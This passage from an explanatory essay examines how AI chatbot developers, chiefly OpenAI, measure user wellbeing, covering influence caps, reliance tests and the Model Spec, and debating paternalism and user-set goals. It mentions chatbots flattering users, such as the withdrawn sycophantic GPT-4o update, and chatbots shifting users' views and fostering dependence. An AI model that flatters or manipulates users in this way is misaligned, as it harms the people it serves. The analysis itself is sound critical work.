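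Measuring the gap is also difficult because nobody can observe preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. Researchers did something close to this in the ChatGPT trial in section 5, asking randomly assigned groups before and after a month of use whom they would talk to about personal issues. Comparing averages would miss the effect of a chatbot that pushed people in opposite directions, but some of the distance measures Kanwal and Tran list would show it because they compare the whole spread of choices.

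A cap on influence also treats teaching and manipulation alike. Kanwal and Tran add a separate rule that a system must not, on average, make people's factual errors worse. One measure they suggest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Someone who gives a false claim an 80% chance of being true scores 0.64, and if a chatbot persuades them to lower that to 20%, they score 0.04. But the two rules can clash. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what kind of education they wanted. A large change like this could exceed the cap even though every fact the students learned was true.

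### What developers say they aim for

Kanwal and Tran would apply these limits to a system that pursues a person's "true experienced well-being", though they accept that no one can observe it. A company has to work with things it can record. Among the companies covered by the sources available here, OpenAI has explained in the most detail what it wants to record and why.

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, not by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also pays attention to whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions,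 and said that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write criteria for judging complex conversations.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document in which the company describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording leaves room for time on site that the company considers beneficial, so someone has to decide which time counts. Erin's evening of videos in section 6 was worth less to her the longer she watched, but the usage log alone wouldn't show when it stopped being beneficial.

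OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, which Search Engine Journal says the company defines as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it will add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT now encourages people who treat it as their main source of emotional support to contact other people and professionals.

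| What OpenAI tracks or tests | What this leaves out |
|---|---|
| Whether people did what they came for | Whether it did them any good. Someone who came to hear that he was right in a quarrel leaves with what he wanted |
| Whether people return daily, weekly or monthly | Why they return. Useful help and dependence look the same in the log |
| Whether replies in test conversations encourage emotional reliance | Whether real users become reliant |
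| Whether replies in test scenarios follow the Model Spec | How people change over months of use |

Return visits are the measure most likely to cause trouble, because people in the live-chat experiment in section 3 said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side. OpenAI doesn't say in the August 2025 post whether return visits affect its release decisions. It says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer at the time, but gives no figures for them.

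The reliance tests assess the chatbot's replies, so they bear on how the objective affects the system's behaviour, not on how that behaviour affects the user. Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's claim that an October 2025 update reduced the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. A cut of 80% could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds that the company built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Testing such cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how many people are affected.

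Anthropic's researchers have studied real conversations using the ratings of disempowerment potential described in section 3, but those ratings cover only what appears in the transcript. The preference model they tested did not discourage disempowering replies, so the broad good aims used in training did not automatically include avoiding disempowerment.

Training may also produce behaviour that differs from a developer's stated aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec. This is partly because training can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and because a model may do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons.

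### Whose idea of a good life?

Even if a developer could measure long-term wellbeing accurately, people would still disagree about whether a chatbot should pursue it when the user asks for something else.

The argument for using a better model of preferences is that what people ask for in the moment is often not what they want on reflection. Erin, for example, watches videos she would rather skip. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and campaigns against smoking, and that medical ethics distinguishes a patient's free choice from one made under coercion or illness. The most ambitious version of this approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Carroll and colleagues class it as a privileged reward because it treats one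 set of preferences as the correct one.

The argument against training on a model of wellbeing is that a company would be replacing the user's choice with its own idea of a good life. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, writing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to what is good for one person. In an example from the Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help with the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user for an ethical justification. Carroll and colleagues add that developers work under commercial pressures that often conflict with users' wellbeing, so profit may influence a company's idea of what is good for its customers.

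OpenAI's policies draw on both arguments. An earlier post about the Model Spec says models should help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid steering them. Yet in August 2025 the company decided that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and go through the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. One can defend this as leaving the decision with the user, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel changed people's minds within minutes, give a good reason for it. But the user asked for an opinion, and the company has decided that getting one wouldn't be good for them.

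The objection is stronger for emotional reliance. Redirecting lonely users towards other people assumes that human company is better for them, which is often true. But in the lab experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had chosen to talk to an AI rated the conversation higher than one with a stranger, and a housebound person may have few people to turn to. The trials in section 5 didn't find that a chatbot's warmth damaged wellbeing over a month, so the case for redirecting lonely users depends mostly on what might happen over longer periods.

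Defenders of long-term interests can reply that a company can't avoid choosing. Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some choices easier and others harder. A chatbot influences people whether it gives opinions on their boyfriends or declines to. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a neutral chatbot, but it doesn't show that all designs interfere equally, because a default that users can switch off by typing one sentence restricts them much less than a fixed rule.

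### Goals the user sets

Defaults of that kind suggest a compromise in which the company sets the starting point and the user can change it. OpenAI describes most of the Model Spec this way, with a few fixed rules for serious harms. Users can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only by asking explicitly, so that a chatbot doesn't start agreeing with someone just because they seem to like it. Tone and style can adapt without an explicit request, which matters because the chatbot's manner largely explained why people became more attached to it in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

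User-set goals answer much of the paternalism objection. If Hugo asked for the coaching, the assistant isn't imposing an idea of thrift on him. But his goal doesn't settle what the assistant should do in July, when he asks it to forget the flat and book a fortnight in Greece. OpenAI ranks instructions by whether they come from the company, a developer or the user, but that ranking doesn't decide between these two requests because both come from Hugo.

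He could deal with this by setting a rule in advance for changing his mind. He might ask the assistant to remind him of the flat once, wait two days and then do as he says. The July Hugo can then have his holiday if he still wants it, but only after considering what he wanted in January. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences may change, which they list as a useful extension. The January Hugo wrote the rule, so it favours him a little, but a two-day wait is a small restriction compared with a year of refusals.

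The compromise does least for people who never set a goal, because the company's default still decides how the chatbot treats them.

### Approval on reflection

A developer could also ask people afterwards whether they endorse how things went. Kanwal and Tran include this as a further limit on the system. They use the person's final preferences, $\theta_T$, to measure dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, and require it to stay below a set level. Dissatisfaction is high when the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative.

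After a year of treats, Hugo is a spender who thinks treats were the best policy. After a year of coaching, he is a saver who thinks coaching was. Both policies pass the test perfectly. Doing nothing fails, because Hugo ends that year as a spender who wishes he had been offered treats, which he would score at 36, against 0 for doing nothing. The test was meant to protect him from influence, but it rejects only the policy that didn't influence him.

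The test has this problem because the system helped produce the person who is reflecting, just as an influenced Bob approves of his own conversion under final reward. A developer could require approval from both the Hugo of January and the Hugo of December. That would rule out the treats, since the saver hates them. It would allow the coaching, because the January Hugo and the coached December Hugo both like it, and the spender who would score it at −1 never comes to exist. Many people would be happy with that result, but the same test would also pass any system that told users what they already wanted to hear and kept them wanting it, including one that reinforced a conspiracy theorist's beliefs for a year.

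Reflection works better when people can draw on facts that the system didn't supply. The delayed ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments had this advantage, since a faulty product disappoints a buyer whatever the chatbot said about it. People seldom get such clear evidence about quarrels or political opinions.
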